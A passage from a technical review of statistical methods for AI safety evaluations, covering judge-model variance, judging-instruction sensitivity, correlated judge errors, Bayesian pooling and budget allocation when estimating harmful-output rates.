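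*CyclicJudge* recommends rotating the five judges across responses so that each scores an equal share. The differences between judges then cancel out, with no more scoring than a single judge would do. Rotation does not correct the five judges' average, which may still be too harsh or too lenient.

### Three judges and 141 responses

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured judge effects on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Four models each responded to 36 of its prompts, three from each of 12 hazard categories, which left 141 items after three refusals were dropped. Three judge models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) each labelled every item as safe or unsafe, eight times for each combination of five wordings of the judging instruction and three temperatures. This produced 50,760 labels and cost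 about $12.

Messing uses "prompt" to mean the judging instruction, not the prompt that the tested models received. A small "prompt" share of the variation in this study is therefore not evidence about whether some requests are riskier than others.

The judges labelled 94% of the items safe on average. Messing reports some shares of the variance among individual labels and others of the variance of that estimated average. Entries marked "about" are calculated from the published figures.

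| Source | Share of variance among labels | Share of variance of the estimated mean |
|---|---|---|
| Judge choice (severity) | about 1% | 43.8% |
| Item, within a hazard category | 18% | 20.8% |
| Item × judge | 44% | 16.7% |
| Judging instruction × judge | about 1% | 12.4% |
| Everything else | about 36% | about 6% |

The two figures of 44% are easy to confuse. The first, which the version of the paper dated 23 April 2026 emphasises, reflects disagreement among judges about which items are safe. The second concerns how strict the judges are overall.

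The columns differ because averaging reduces some components much more than others. It divides the item × judge component by the 423 pairings of item and judge, and 44/423 is about 0.10. The severity component is only about 0.8% of the variance among labels, but averaging divides it by three judges, which leaves 0.27. The 43.8% therefore can't be compared with SHARP's 15% for models or any other share of the variation among responses. It describes the uncertainty of one average in one design, and would change if Messing added judges or items.

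The published figures imply that the judges' overall rates have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. This is small relative to the variation among labels but large relative to a harmful-output rate of 6%. The estimate is also very uncertain because it comes from only three judges. The chi-squared method used earlier for models gives a range for the true variance from about a quarter of the estimated variance to 40 times the estimated variance.

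Stronger judges did not agree more than the original ones. On a subset of 24 items, the item × judge share of the variation among labels was 24% for the original three judges and 61% for three stronger ones (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The share also depends on the scale used to calculate it, as it does for any rare outcome. For the full set of items, it rises from 44% to 87% when Messing uses a logistic model.

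Messing used the variance components to project how precise smaller designs would be. The simplest design has one judge label each item once, using one instruction. Using three judges and three instructions takes nine times as many labels and cuts the standard error by 49%. The full design takes 120 times as many labels as the simplest, but its standard error is only about 5% lower than that of the nine-label design. Most of its extra labels are repeats, which don't reduce the uncertainty from having only three judges and 141 items.

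These projections apply to the average over all four models, not to comparisons between them. Messing acknowledges that the analysis does not capture interactions between the tested model and the judge, such as a judge's bias against one model. Any such bias is included in the item × judge component, which the calculation treats as independent from item to item, but the bias would recur in all of that model's 35 or so items. If only a tenth of the item × judge variance came from such bias, it would add more to the variance of the estimated mean than judge severity does.

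### Twelve instructions for one judge

The wording of the judging instruction seems to matter far more in a second study. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected one response from each of six models to each of 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. One judge model, Claude Sonnet 4-6, then labelled the same responses under 12 different instructions. DeepSeek V3's measured harmful-output rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the instruction.

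Zhang varied the judge's instructions in two ways. The judge had to either assess each claim in the response separately or give a single overall assessment, and the instructions either gave it the persona of a safety expert or used neutral language. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations, all with the same definition of harm. The next table shows the published rates, averaged over the six models.

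| Instruction | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, expert persona | 6.6% | 5.7% | 15.8% |
| Claim by claim, neutral | 10.2% | 8.9% | 17.2% |
| Overall assessment, expert persona | 12.9% | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| Overall assessment, neutral | 14.5% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

Most of the variation comes from rewording rather than from the deliberate changes. For DeepSeek V3, versions of a single combination differed by up to 20.1 points, out of a total range of 24.2. The third version gave the highest rate in every row. Zhang suggests that its wording makes the judge stricter, but the system prompts of the third versions share little distinctive wording. The cause may instead be the accompanying messages that present each request and response.

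Differences between the tested models account for about 72% of the variance in the 72 published rates, the judge's instruction for 15%, and the interaction between model and instruction for 12%. Every instruction was applied to the same responses, so the interaction does not come from chance variation in the responses.

The interaction between the judge's instructions and the model being judged matters most for models with similar rates. GLM-5's measured rate was on average 3.8 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4-6's with claim-by-claim instructions, but the average gap was almost exactly zero with overall assessments. The wording did not affect the clearest difference, as DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 instructions.

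The effect is also concentrated in copyright requests. Their rate varied by 39.6 points across instructions, compared with at most 5.4 points for any other category. They make up a quarter of the requests but account for at least three quarters of the range in the overall average. Larsen also found that responses to copyright requests were unusually unstable, which raises similar doubts about using this category in a general safety score.

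Zhang also tried three judge models, but gave them different instructions. Sonnet was stricter than the other two when the instructions matched. With the third versions of the instructions, it flagged 17.0% of responses, compared with 14.2% for GLM-5. MiniMax M2's rate was about 3 points lower than Sonnet's on matching instructions. GLM-5 looks strictest if the differences in instructions are ignored, because it received all the third versions, while Sonnet flagged 7.9% and MiniMax M2 8.6% on other versions.

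### Why the two studies seem to disagree about wording

Messing concludes that rewording the judging instruction is not worth much effort, since wording accounts for less than 5% of the variance. Zhang finds that rewording can nearly triple a model's measured rate. Much of the disagreement arises because Zhang reports the gap between the highest and lowest rates across 12 instructions, whereas Messing reports a share of the variation among labels. By Messing's measure, the instruction's main effect in Zhang's data is only about 1.5%, because chance and differences between items account for most of the variation in yes-or-no labels.

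A fairer comparison uses the standard deviation of the measured rate across wordings, for one judge and averaged over the tested models. This is about 4 percentage points in Zhang's data and about 2.5 in Messing's, so in both studies rewording can change a harmful-output rate enough to matter.

Messing's main effect of wording is small partly because rewording an instruction may make one judge stricter and another more lenient. These changes cancel when averaged over judges and appear in the instruction × judge component instead. Zhang's main analysis uses only one judge, so they can't cancel there.

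The materials also differed. Zhang wrote each version independently, while Messing's rewordings were close paraphrases produced by an AI model. Messing describes the resulting estimate as a lower bound. No hazard category makes up more than about a twelfth of Messing's items, so a single ambiguous subject could not dominate the result as copyright did in Zhang's. Giving several judges the same responses and Zhang's 12 instructions would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the instructions and how much from the choice of judge.

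### Agreement and correctness

Neither analysis shows which judge or instruction is right, because variance components measure *reliability*, which is how little the result changes when another judge or wording is used. If every judge misses the same harmful response, the variance between judges on that item is zero. The judge in Chang and colleagues' study missed many refusals, so collecting more labels from it would have made the average more precise but still wrong.

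Using several judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. When their errors have an average correlation of ρ, k judges are equivalent to k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones, by the same reasoning as the design effect for repeated responses. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), ρ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors were independent, this would be expected to happen on fewer than one item in the whole test.

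*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight judges, which were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Shared errors remained when the researchers varied the judges' model families, instruction styles or training seeds. Judges from different companies are therefore not necessarily independent. Neither result comes from a test of harmful outputs, so the exact numbers may not apply to them.

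Disagreement among judge models is still a useful warning that a label may be wrong. In a separate test, Messing compared judge models with nine people who assessed whether 50 responses about political institutions favoured one country over another. A single combination of judge, instruction and temperature matched the human majority 76% of the time on average, and averaging over judges and temperatures raised this to 80%. The judge models always matched the majority on the third of items where their labels varied least, but only 55% of the time on the third where their labels varied most. Testers could therefore send the disputed items to human reviewers first, but they would also need to check some unanimous ones to find errors that all the judges share.

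Shared errors can distort comparisons even if the judge treats all models alike. Suppose that a judge detects 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. A model with a true harmful-output rate of 1% has a measured rate of 3.8%, and a model with a true rate of 2% has a measured rate of 4.5%. The second model produces twice as much harm, but its measured rate is only about a fifth higher. If testers know both error rates, they can recover the true one:

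true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Testers need human labels to estimate the judge's error rates, and when harm is rare, the correction is sensitive to small mistakes in those estimates. If the testers in this example believed that the false-alarm rate was 2.5% instead of 3%, they would estimate the second model's true rate at 2.6%. The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates for every model, which is false when there is judge × model bias.

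Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this general type can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This seriously constrains tests of the newest models, because a clearly better judge may not exist.

### Estimating judge bias and model performance together

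Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have developed statistical models that estimate the judges' biases and the tested models' performance in one analysis. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe the basic form, which resembles the crossed model:

score = overall mean + judge + tested model + (judge × tested model)

The sum is on a hidden continuous scale, and estimated cut-off points convert it into grades from 1 to 10. For yes-or-no labels, the same approach uses log-odds. The analysis is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect rather than a single estimate.

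The running example uses simulated data in which a human expert and an AI judge both grade two language models' answers to the same 50 questions. The analysis finds that the AI judge is harsher than the expert and that the first model is better than the second. The researcher can therefore choose the first model while still correcting the judge. When a second AI judge is added, the judge × model terms suggest that each AI judge favours the language model from its own family, although the ranges overlap too much for a firm conclusion.

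With more judges, the analysis can treat human and AI judges as two groups, each with its own average severity. Individual judges vary around their group's average, much as households varied around their district's average. Other terms can account for disagreement about particular items or a preference for longer answers.

This approach can also explain why judges disagree. In one simulated dataset, the judges rank the items similarly, but the AI judges are more severe, which accounts for most of the disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, is below zero for this dataset, which would normally suggest that the grades are useless. Agreement rises substantially when Dubois and colleagues remove the estimated severity effects. A tester who relied on alpha alone might have discarded judges that were adequate for comparing models.

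The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a shorter introduction to the framework, points readers to open-source code for these models. All the examples use simulated data, so they show that the method can detect the kinds of bias the researchers built in, but not how common those biases are among real judges. The results also depend on what the analyst treats as correct. The examples use human grades, which also contain errors, and in Messing's political test the nine people agreed only moderately with one another. Without human grades, the analysis can show that one judge favours a language model more than the other judges do, but if all the judges favour it equally, the analysis will attribute the higher scores to the model's performance.

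## Using variance components to design an evaluation

A tester can use the variance components from one test to predict how precise a different test would be before running it. If the tester knows roughly how much prompts, settings, judges and chance each contribute to the variation, they can work out whether to collect the next thousand responses from new prompts or new settings, or to spend the money on a second judge instead. The best choice depends on the purpose of the test, such as ranking several models, checking whether one model's harmful-output rate is below a limit, or finding the settings in which a model fails.

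### What counts as error for each decision

An effect that shifts every model's rate equally does not change their ranking, but it is an error when a tester compares one model's rate with a fixed limit. The coefficient Φ therefore counts this effect as error, and G does not. When a tester is looking for the settings where a model fails, the differences between settings are what the tester is trying to measure.

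| Component | Ranking models | Checking one model against a limit | Comparing one model's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Result | Result | Cancels |
| Prompt | Cancels | Error | Cancels |
| Setting | Cancels | Error | Result |
| Prompt × model | Error | Error | Cancels |
| Model × setting | Error | Error | Result |
| Prompt × setting | Cancels | Error | Error |
| Prompt × model × setting | Error | Error | Error |
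| Judge severity | Cancels | Error | Cancels |
| Judge × model | Error | Error | Cancels |
| Chance in responses and labels | Error | Error | Error |

The table assumes that the tested prompts, settings and judges represent a larger population. If a company will run a model in only one setting, that setting's effect is part of the result, and there is no need to test others.

The model × setting component is a source of error when an evaluation ranks models, so a test that averages over many settings ranks them well. When the goal is to find failures, however, that component is the main finding, and a report that gives only the averages leaves it out.

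### How much repeated responses are worth

Repeats are the easiest data to collect, but several responses to one prompt tend to agree, so each new one adds less information than a response to a new prompt. The design effect mentioned earlier measures this loss, and its formula follows from the correlation between responses. Let V be the variance of a single label and ρ the intraclass correlation between labels of responses to the same prompt. The variance of the sum of k labels contains k variances, each equal to V, and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to ρV. Dividing by k² gives the variance of their average:

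V/k × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The factor in brackets is the design effect. It is the ratio of this variance to the variance that k unrelated labels would give.

The running example of yes-or-no outcomes has an intraclass correlation of 0.25, so 50 responses to each of 100 prompts have a design effect of 13.25. Those 5,000 responses estimate the mean rate as precisely as 377 responses, each to a different prompt. Unlimited responses to the same 100 prompts would be equivalent to only 400. Collecting 25 responses to each of 200 prompts keeps the total at 5,000 but raises the equivalent to 714.

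For a fixed total of T responses with M per prompt, the variance of the estimate is (M × between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance)/T. This is smallest when M is 1, so one response per prompt is best if new prompts cost nothing. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a different statistic, whose variance has the same form.

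Prompts do cost something, however, since experts may have to write each one and check that it tests the intended danger. Suppose that a prompt costs c and a response costs d, so that n prompts with k responses each cost n(c + kd). The variance of the mean rate is (B + W/k)/n, where B is the variance between prompts and W the variance within them. Multiplying the two removes n and leaves the quantity to minimise:

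(B + W/k)(c + kd) = Bc + Wd + kBd + Wc/k

Only the last two terms depend on k. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

best k = √[(W/B) × (c/d)]

An intraclass correlation of 0.25 means that the variance within prompts, W, is three times the variance between prompts, B. The best number of responses per prompt is about 1.7 if a prompt costs the same as a response, and 5.5 if it costs ten times as much. In the second case, any number from 3 to 10 gives a variance within 9% of the lowest possible for the same money, but 50 gives 2.7 times the lowest.

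Evaluations of rare harm need more responses per prompt. When safety training cut the mean rate in the running example to 0.23%, the prompt share of single-response variance fell to about 5%, which makes the within-prompt variance W 19 times the between-prompt variance B. The best number of responses per prompt rises to 4.4 if a prompt and a response cost the same, and to 13.8 if a prompt costs ten times as much as a response.

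### Repeating only some prompts

A tester who collects one response per prompt may get the right rate but cannot show how precisely it measures those particular prompts. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, using an example of 880 coding tasks with five planned runs per task. If all five runs of every task would agree, a single run of each gives the exact score. But the same single-run results could come from tasks whose runs often disagree, and then the score could be wrong.

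Cheng and colleagues propose repeating only a random subset of tasks. With a budget of 1,100 runs, the evaluator runs every task once and 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time, then counts how often the pairs disagree. According to one of their formulas, if all 220 pairs agree, the average over the 4,400 planned runs is within about 1 percentage point of the estimate, at 95% confidence. With no repeats, the margin is 4.6 points. They also replayed recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, for 16 model configurations. For 15 of them, a related method produced narrower intervals on average than simple random sampling, and the median reduction in width was 30.6%.

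This is useful for checking that a value is below a limit, because the whole interval must lie below the limit to confirm it. But the guarantee covers only the planned runs of the chosen tasks. The uncertainty in a claim about new prompts must also include the variance between prompts, which repeated runs cannot reduce.

A tester can also give more repeats to the prompts whose responses vary most. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluations need a theory of capability, describes a way to do this in two steps. The tester first runs every prompt a few times to estimate the standard deviation of its results, then divides the remaining runs among the prompts in proportion to those standard deviations. A prompt with a harmful-output rate of 50% has a standard deviation of 0.5, so it would get about five times as many of the remaining runs as a prompt with a rate of 1%, whose standard deviation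 is about 0.1.

This procedure can fail when harmful responses are rare. A prompt that produces them 5% of the time has a 77% chance of producing none in five attempts. Its estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the tester gives it no further runs and records it as safe. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work showing that estimates from a small pilot can make this kind of allocation less efficient than dividing the runs equally. Giving every prompt a minimum number of additional runs would reduce these problems.

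### Projecting the error of a crossed design

For a test with several factors, the generalizability formula given earlier extends to judges. Suppose each model answers p prompts in s settings with r responses per cell, and J judges label every response. The error variance of a model's average score, for ranking, is

V(PM)/p + V(MS)/s + V(MJ)/J + V(PMS)/(ps) + V(noise)/(psr) + V(J × response)/(psrJ)

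Here J inside a V stands for the judge factor. For checking a limit, the tester adds

V(P)/p + V(S)/s + V(J)/J + V(PS)/(ps)

Each purchase shrinks only the terms that contain its number in the denominator.

| Purchase | Components whose contribution shrinks |
|---|---|
| More prompts | Prompt and all its interactions, noise, judge × response |
| More settings | Setting and all its interactions, noise, judge × response |
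| More judges | Judge severity, judge × model, judge × response |
| More responses per cell | Noise, judge × response |

Specialists call this calculation a *D-study*, short for decision study. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, treats it as an optimisation in which the tester assigns a cost to each item and rater, then finds the combination of items and raters that gives the highest reliability for each budget.

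The next table does this for the crossed example from the section on nested and crossed factors, whose components add up to 10. It adds three invented judge components: 0.3 for severity, 0.2 for judge × model and 0.5 for judge × response. The budget is 2,400 calls per model. Each response and each label uses one call, and prompts don't count toward the budget.

| Prompts | Settings | Judges | Responses per cell | Standard error for ranking | Standard error for a limit |
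|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| 1,200 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 1.23 |
| 75 | 8 | 3, each labelling every response | 1 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 150 | 8 | 5, taking turns | 1 | 0.34 | 0.52 |

In the first two designs, using ten times as many prompts makes almost no difference. Both use only one setting and one judge, which add an error variance of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 to the ranking regardless of the number of prompts. The standard error therefore cannot fall below 0.84 for ranking models, or 1.22 for comparing a model with a fixed limit. The standard deviation among models is only 1, so neither design can rank them well.

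If the tester samples a factor only once, some error will remain however many samples they take of the other factors. The tester can't detect this error from the data, because the factor's interactions merge with other variance components. The usual error bars, calculated from 1,200 prompts, would be tiny despite this error.

The last design has less than half the standard error of the first at the same cost. More than half of its remaining error variance for ranking (0.0625 of 0.1175) comes from the model × setting interaction, so the next step should be to add more settings. Gringras's projection for a larger scaffold study used the same kind of calculation and supported adding more benchmarks.

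### Why more prompts cannot replace a second judge

Anand measured the floor left by a single judge, although for the quality of responses rather than their harmfulness. The study compared 42 *systems* (14 models with three prompt configurations each). The systems answered questions from three public benchmarks and one new set, and nine judge models each scored the responses three times from 0 to 5. Including extra copies of some systems, this gave about 350,000 judgments.

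The statistical model has main effects for systems, items (the questions) and judges, all the interactions among them, and noise. For ranking systems, the system × judge term in the error variance is its component divided by the number of judges. The number of items does not appear in it. With one judge and unlimited items, the generalizability coefficient therefore approaches a ceiling:

G = V(system) / [V(system) + V(system × judge)]

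On MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, the estimated components were 0.044 for systems and 0.286 for system × item. The published ceiling of 0.600 implies about 0.029 for system × judge. That is only a tenth of the system × item component, but the test averages over many items and uses only one judge. The table below, partly calculated from the published figures, shows the effect of adding items.

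| Items, with one judge | Error from system × judge | All other error | Smallest significant difference between two systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.63 points |
| 80 | 0.029 | 0.008 | 0.54 points |
| Unlimited | 0.029 | 0 | about 0.47 points |

Dividing a fixed number of labels among more judges makes it possible to detect smaller differences between systems. With these variance components, 150 labels from one judge on 150 items can distinguish systems that score 0.51 points apart, while 150 labels from five judges on 30 items can distinguish systems 0.37 points apart. On MT-Bench, Anand found that the best split was 30 items and 4 judges for 120 calls, and 108 items and 10 judges for 1,080 calls. Running each judge once per item was best at every budget.

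The last column of the table, which Anand calls the minimum detectable difference, gives the smallest observed difference that reaches significance at the 5% level. The name is slightly optimistic, because if the true difference between two systems were exactly that large, the observed difference would be significant only about half the time. For an 80% chance, the true difference must be about 1.4 times as large.

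The ceiling depends heavily on which judges the study includes. Three of the nine were a deliberately weak model, an outdated model and a duplicate of another judge, so Anand treats the result from the other six as the main one.

| Item set | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for G = 0.8 with 30 items (nine / six) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 / 5 |
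| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 / 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 / 1 |
| Screened set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 / 1 |

Changing the task given to the judges can help more than adding judges. Replacing a generic rubric with MT-Bench's own scoring instructions, scale and reference answers cut the number of judges needed for a G of 0.8 from 18 to 3 on matched material. Asking judges to pick the better of two responses instead of scoring each one raised the one-judge ceiling to 0.986, although this estimate rests on only 11 systems. Pairwise judging also introduced a bias, since a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. Pairwise judging could help rank models by harmfulness, but it cannot show whether a model's rate of harmful outputs is below a limit, because the less harmful of two responses may still be harmful.

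The same reservation applies to the screened set. Anand built it from questions on which systems had scored very differently in a pilot, which makes it efficient for ranking systems. A safety tester who kept only the prompts that separate models would drop those that every model refuses and those that every model answers harmfully, so the remaining prompts would not give a meaningful harmful-output rate.

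On MT-Bench, differences between configurations of the same model made up 55.7% of the variance between systems. When Anand treated the model, rather than the system, as the object of measurement, the nine-judge ceiling fell from 0.600 to 0.404. A company that buys a model and writes its own system prompt needs the lower figure.

### Small samples and partial pooling

The number of cells in a crossed design grows quickly, and an agent task can cost hundreds of dollars, so many cells will contain only a few responses. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for such sparse data, which fits Bayesian multilevel models where each group's estimate also draws on data from the other groups.

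This borrowing is called *partial pooling*. With no pooling, each cell's rate is simply its own average, which is very noisy if the cell has ten responses. With complete pooling, every cell gets the overall average, which ignores real differences. Partial pooling gives a weighted average of the two. In the simplest case, the weight on the cell's own average is

B / (B + W/k)

where B is the variance between cells, W the variance within them and k the number of responses in the cell. If W is three times B, a cell with ten responses gets a weight of 77% on its own average, and a cell with two responses gets 40%.

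Partial pooling helps testers avoid pursuing differences that arose by chance. Suppose that six models in eight settings all have a true harmful-output rate of 2%, and a tester collects 20 independent responses in each of the 48 cells. There is a 29% chance that at least one cell will show a rate of 15% or more. A partially pooled analysis would move that cell's estimated rate most of the way back to the overall average.

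In one worked example, Luettgau and colleagues estimate Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance at 47% on 1,257 coding questions (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions (83% to 85%). A plain average of all the answers would be about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning. The multilevel model weights the two domains equally, so its overall estimate is midway between them, with an interval wide enough to span both. Equal weighting is a choice, and for a harmful-output rate the weights should follow the expected mix of requests instead.

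In another example, with less data per task, four models attempted 165 agent tasks from GAIA, with about ten attempts per task at each level of reasoning effort. Most tasks had success rates near 0 or 1. A *beta-binomial* model, which gives each task its own probability and allows those probabilities to cluster near 0 and 1, fitted better than an ordinary binomial model. In this model's estimates, more reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks. Larsen's results showed that responses to harmful requests can cluster in the same way.

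Pooling is risky in safety testing because it cannot distinguish a high count that arose by chance from a cell that really is dangerous. Suppose the average rate across cells is 2% and one cell produces 4 harmful responses in 10. The pooled estimate for that cell depends on how much variation in log-odds is assumed between cells.

| Assumed standard deviation between cells (log-odds) | Most probable rate for the cell with 4 harmful responses in 10 |
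|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 32% |
| No pooling | 40% |

In practice the analysis estimates this standard deviation from all the cells, but when data are scarce, the *prior*, the analyst's starting assumption, strongly influences the estimate. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior assigns only a 5% probability to a standard deviation above 0.2. The thousands of answers per domain in that example outweigh the prior, but ten responses per cell would not. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what the prior implies before fitting the model. Testers should also publish the raw counts beside the pooled estimates and collect fresh responses in any cell that looks bad before dismissing the result.

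One of their rules is risky for the same reason. They treat two models as equivalent if the interval for one lies inside the interval for the other. But an interval may be wide only because there is little data. If a setting produced no harmful responses in 10 attempts, a simple Bayesian interval for its rate runs from 0 to 24%. This contains an interval of 1.5% to 2.5% from a well-tested setting, so the two would count as equivalent under the rule, although the first setting's rate could be ten times as high. A safer test is to estimate the difference between the two rates and check whether all its plausible values are small enough to ignore.

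Luettgau and colleagues argue for basing decisions about limits on probabilities, because few people would treat a measured 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as dangerous when the threshold is 25%. In the earlier example, where 20 responses to each of 100 prompts gave a measured rate of 6.8%, there is roughly a 19% chance that the rate for similar prompts is above the 8% limit. A developer can decide in advance how large a chance is acceptable.

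### From a pilot to a main study

Testers rarely know the components before they start, so they need a pilot. The following procedure combines the methods above.

1. Write down the decision, and the prompts, model versions and settings it concerns. This determines which components are errors.
2. Run a small, fully crossed pilot with at least two fresh responses in every cell. For example, 40 prompts, 4 models and 4 settings with two responses per cell require 1,280 responses. Have three judges label all of them, which adds 3,840 labels.
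3. Estimate the components, then run the same analysis on simulated data in which one of the factors has no effect.
4. Put the estimates into the projection formulas and compare designs that cost the same. Repeat this with pessimistic values for the components that the pilot measured poorly.
5. Run the main study with the same prompts for every model, and rotate the judges.
6. Report separate rates for each model and setting if the model × setting interaction is large.

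The simulation in step 3 guards against mistaking chance for real variation. If every cell had a true rate of 5%, the observed rates from ten responses each would still have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. A good estimator subtracts this chance variation, but with few units it may not do so accurately. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) measured models' preferences with five instruments, then simulated studies of the same size in which the instruments had no effect. The paper used the share of variation that the analysis still attributed to the instruments as a floor for judging the real result.

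Pessimistic values matter in step 4 because four settings are too few to estimate precisely how much settings vary. By the chi-squared method used earlier for models, the true variance could be anywhere from a third of the pilot estimate to 14 times that estimate. If a design is adequate only when the estimate is exactly right, the tester should add more settings to the pilot before choosing a design.

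For step 6, what counts as large depends on the conclusions readers will draw. In the crossed example, the model × setting component is half the size of the model component. Two models whose average scores differ by one standard deviation would then rank in the opposite order in about one setting in six, so a single ranking would mislead the users of those settings.

### The cost of crossing every factor

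Full crossing can require a lot of data. With 150 prompts, 6 models, 8 settings and 5 judges, collecting one response for each combination of prompt, model and setting produces 7,200 responses, which need 36,000 labels. But testers only need to cross the factors whose units they will compare.

It is easiest to save on judges because most tests do not aim to compare them. If the five judges take turns, with one labeling each response, the number of labels falls to 7,200. *CyclicJudge* tested this on MT-Bench with five judge calls per question. The top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of simulated tests when one judge did all the scoring, 27% when all five judges scored a single response, and 20% when the five took turns on five responses. But this comparison counts only judge calls, and taking turns required five responses per question instead of one. For agents whose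 runs cost far more than a label, it may be cheaper to have several judges label each run. Messing also projected that a few judges and instructions would give most of the available precision.

Instead of running the same 150 prompts in all eight settings, the tester could run a different 150 in each, for 1,200 prompts in total. For the same number of responses, this slightly improves the ranking of models, lowering the standard error in the budget example from 0.34 to 0.33, provided that every model gets the same pairs of prompt and setting. But comparisons between one model's settings become much less precise, because each setting has its own prompts. Leaving aside the judges, the standard error of the difference between two settings doubles, from 0.16 to 0.33. Running the same prompts in every setting is therefore the better design when the tester wants to know in which settings a model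 fails.

The pilot still needs full crossing, at least on a small scale, so that the tester can judge whether an interaction is small enough to leave out of the main study.

### Worst cases

Averages hide worst cases, even when they are precise. A test designed to estimate the average rate of harmful responses with the smallest error may collect too few responses in each cell to reveal a rare failure. If a model responds harmfully 1% of the time in one cell, a tester needs 299 independent responses from that cell for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful response. For other low rates, the number needed is about 3 divided by the rate. Meeting this standard in 48 cells would take more than 14,000 responses.

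Searching in stages requires fewer responses. Twenty responses in each of the 48 cells, 960 in all, give at least a 95% chance of seeing a harmful response from any particular cell with a rate of 14% or more. The tester can then use the rest of the budget on cells that produced a harmful response and on those where failure would matter most. The follow-up must use new responses, because some cells will have been selected only by chance.

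Variance components help evaluators decide how long to keep searching for the worst cells. If the log-odds of a harmful response have a mean of −4 across cells and a standard deviation of 1, a typical cell has a rate of 1.8%, but the worst of 48 would be expected to lie about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, at a rate of nearly 15%. If the standard deviation were only 0.2, the worst would be under 3%, and the search could stop much sooner. This estimate assumes that the log-odds follow a normal distribution even in the tail, which Jones and colleagues found to be a poor assumption for individual queries, so it is better for setting priorities than for declaring untested cells safe.

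These calculations also assume that prompts are drawn at random. An attacker can try many wordings and keep the one that works, so the relevant rate is the highest among them, not the average. Angell and colleagues found that a single rewording could raise a rate from one in a million to 19%. Testing against deliberate attacks therefore needs people or programs that search for harmful responses as an attacker would, budgeted separately from rate estimation.
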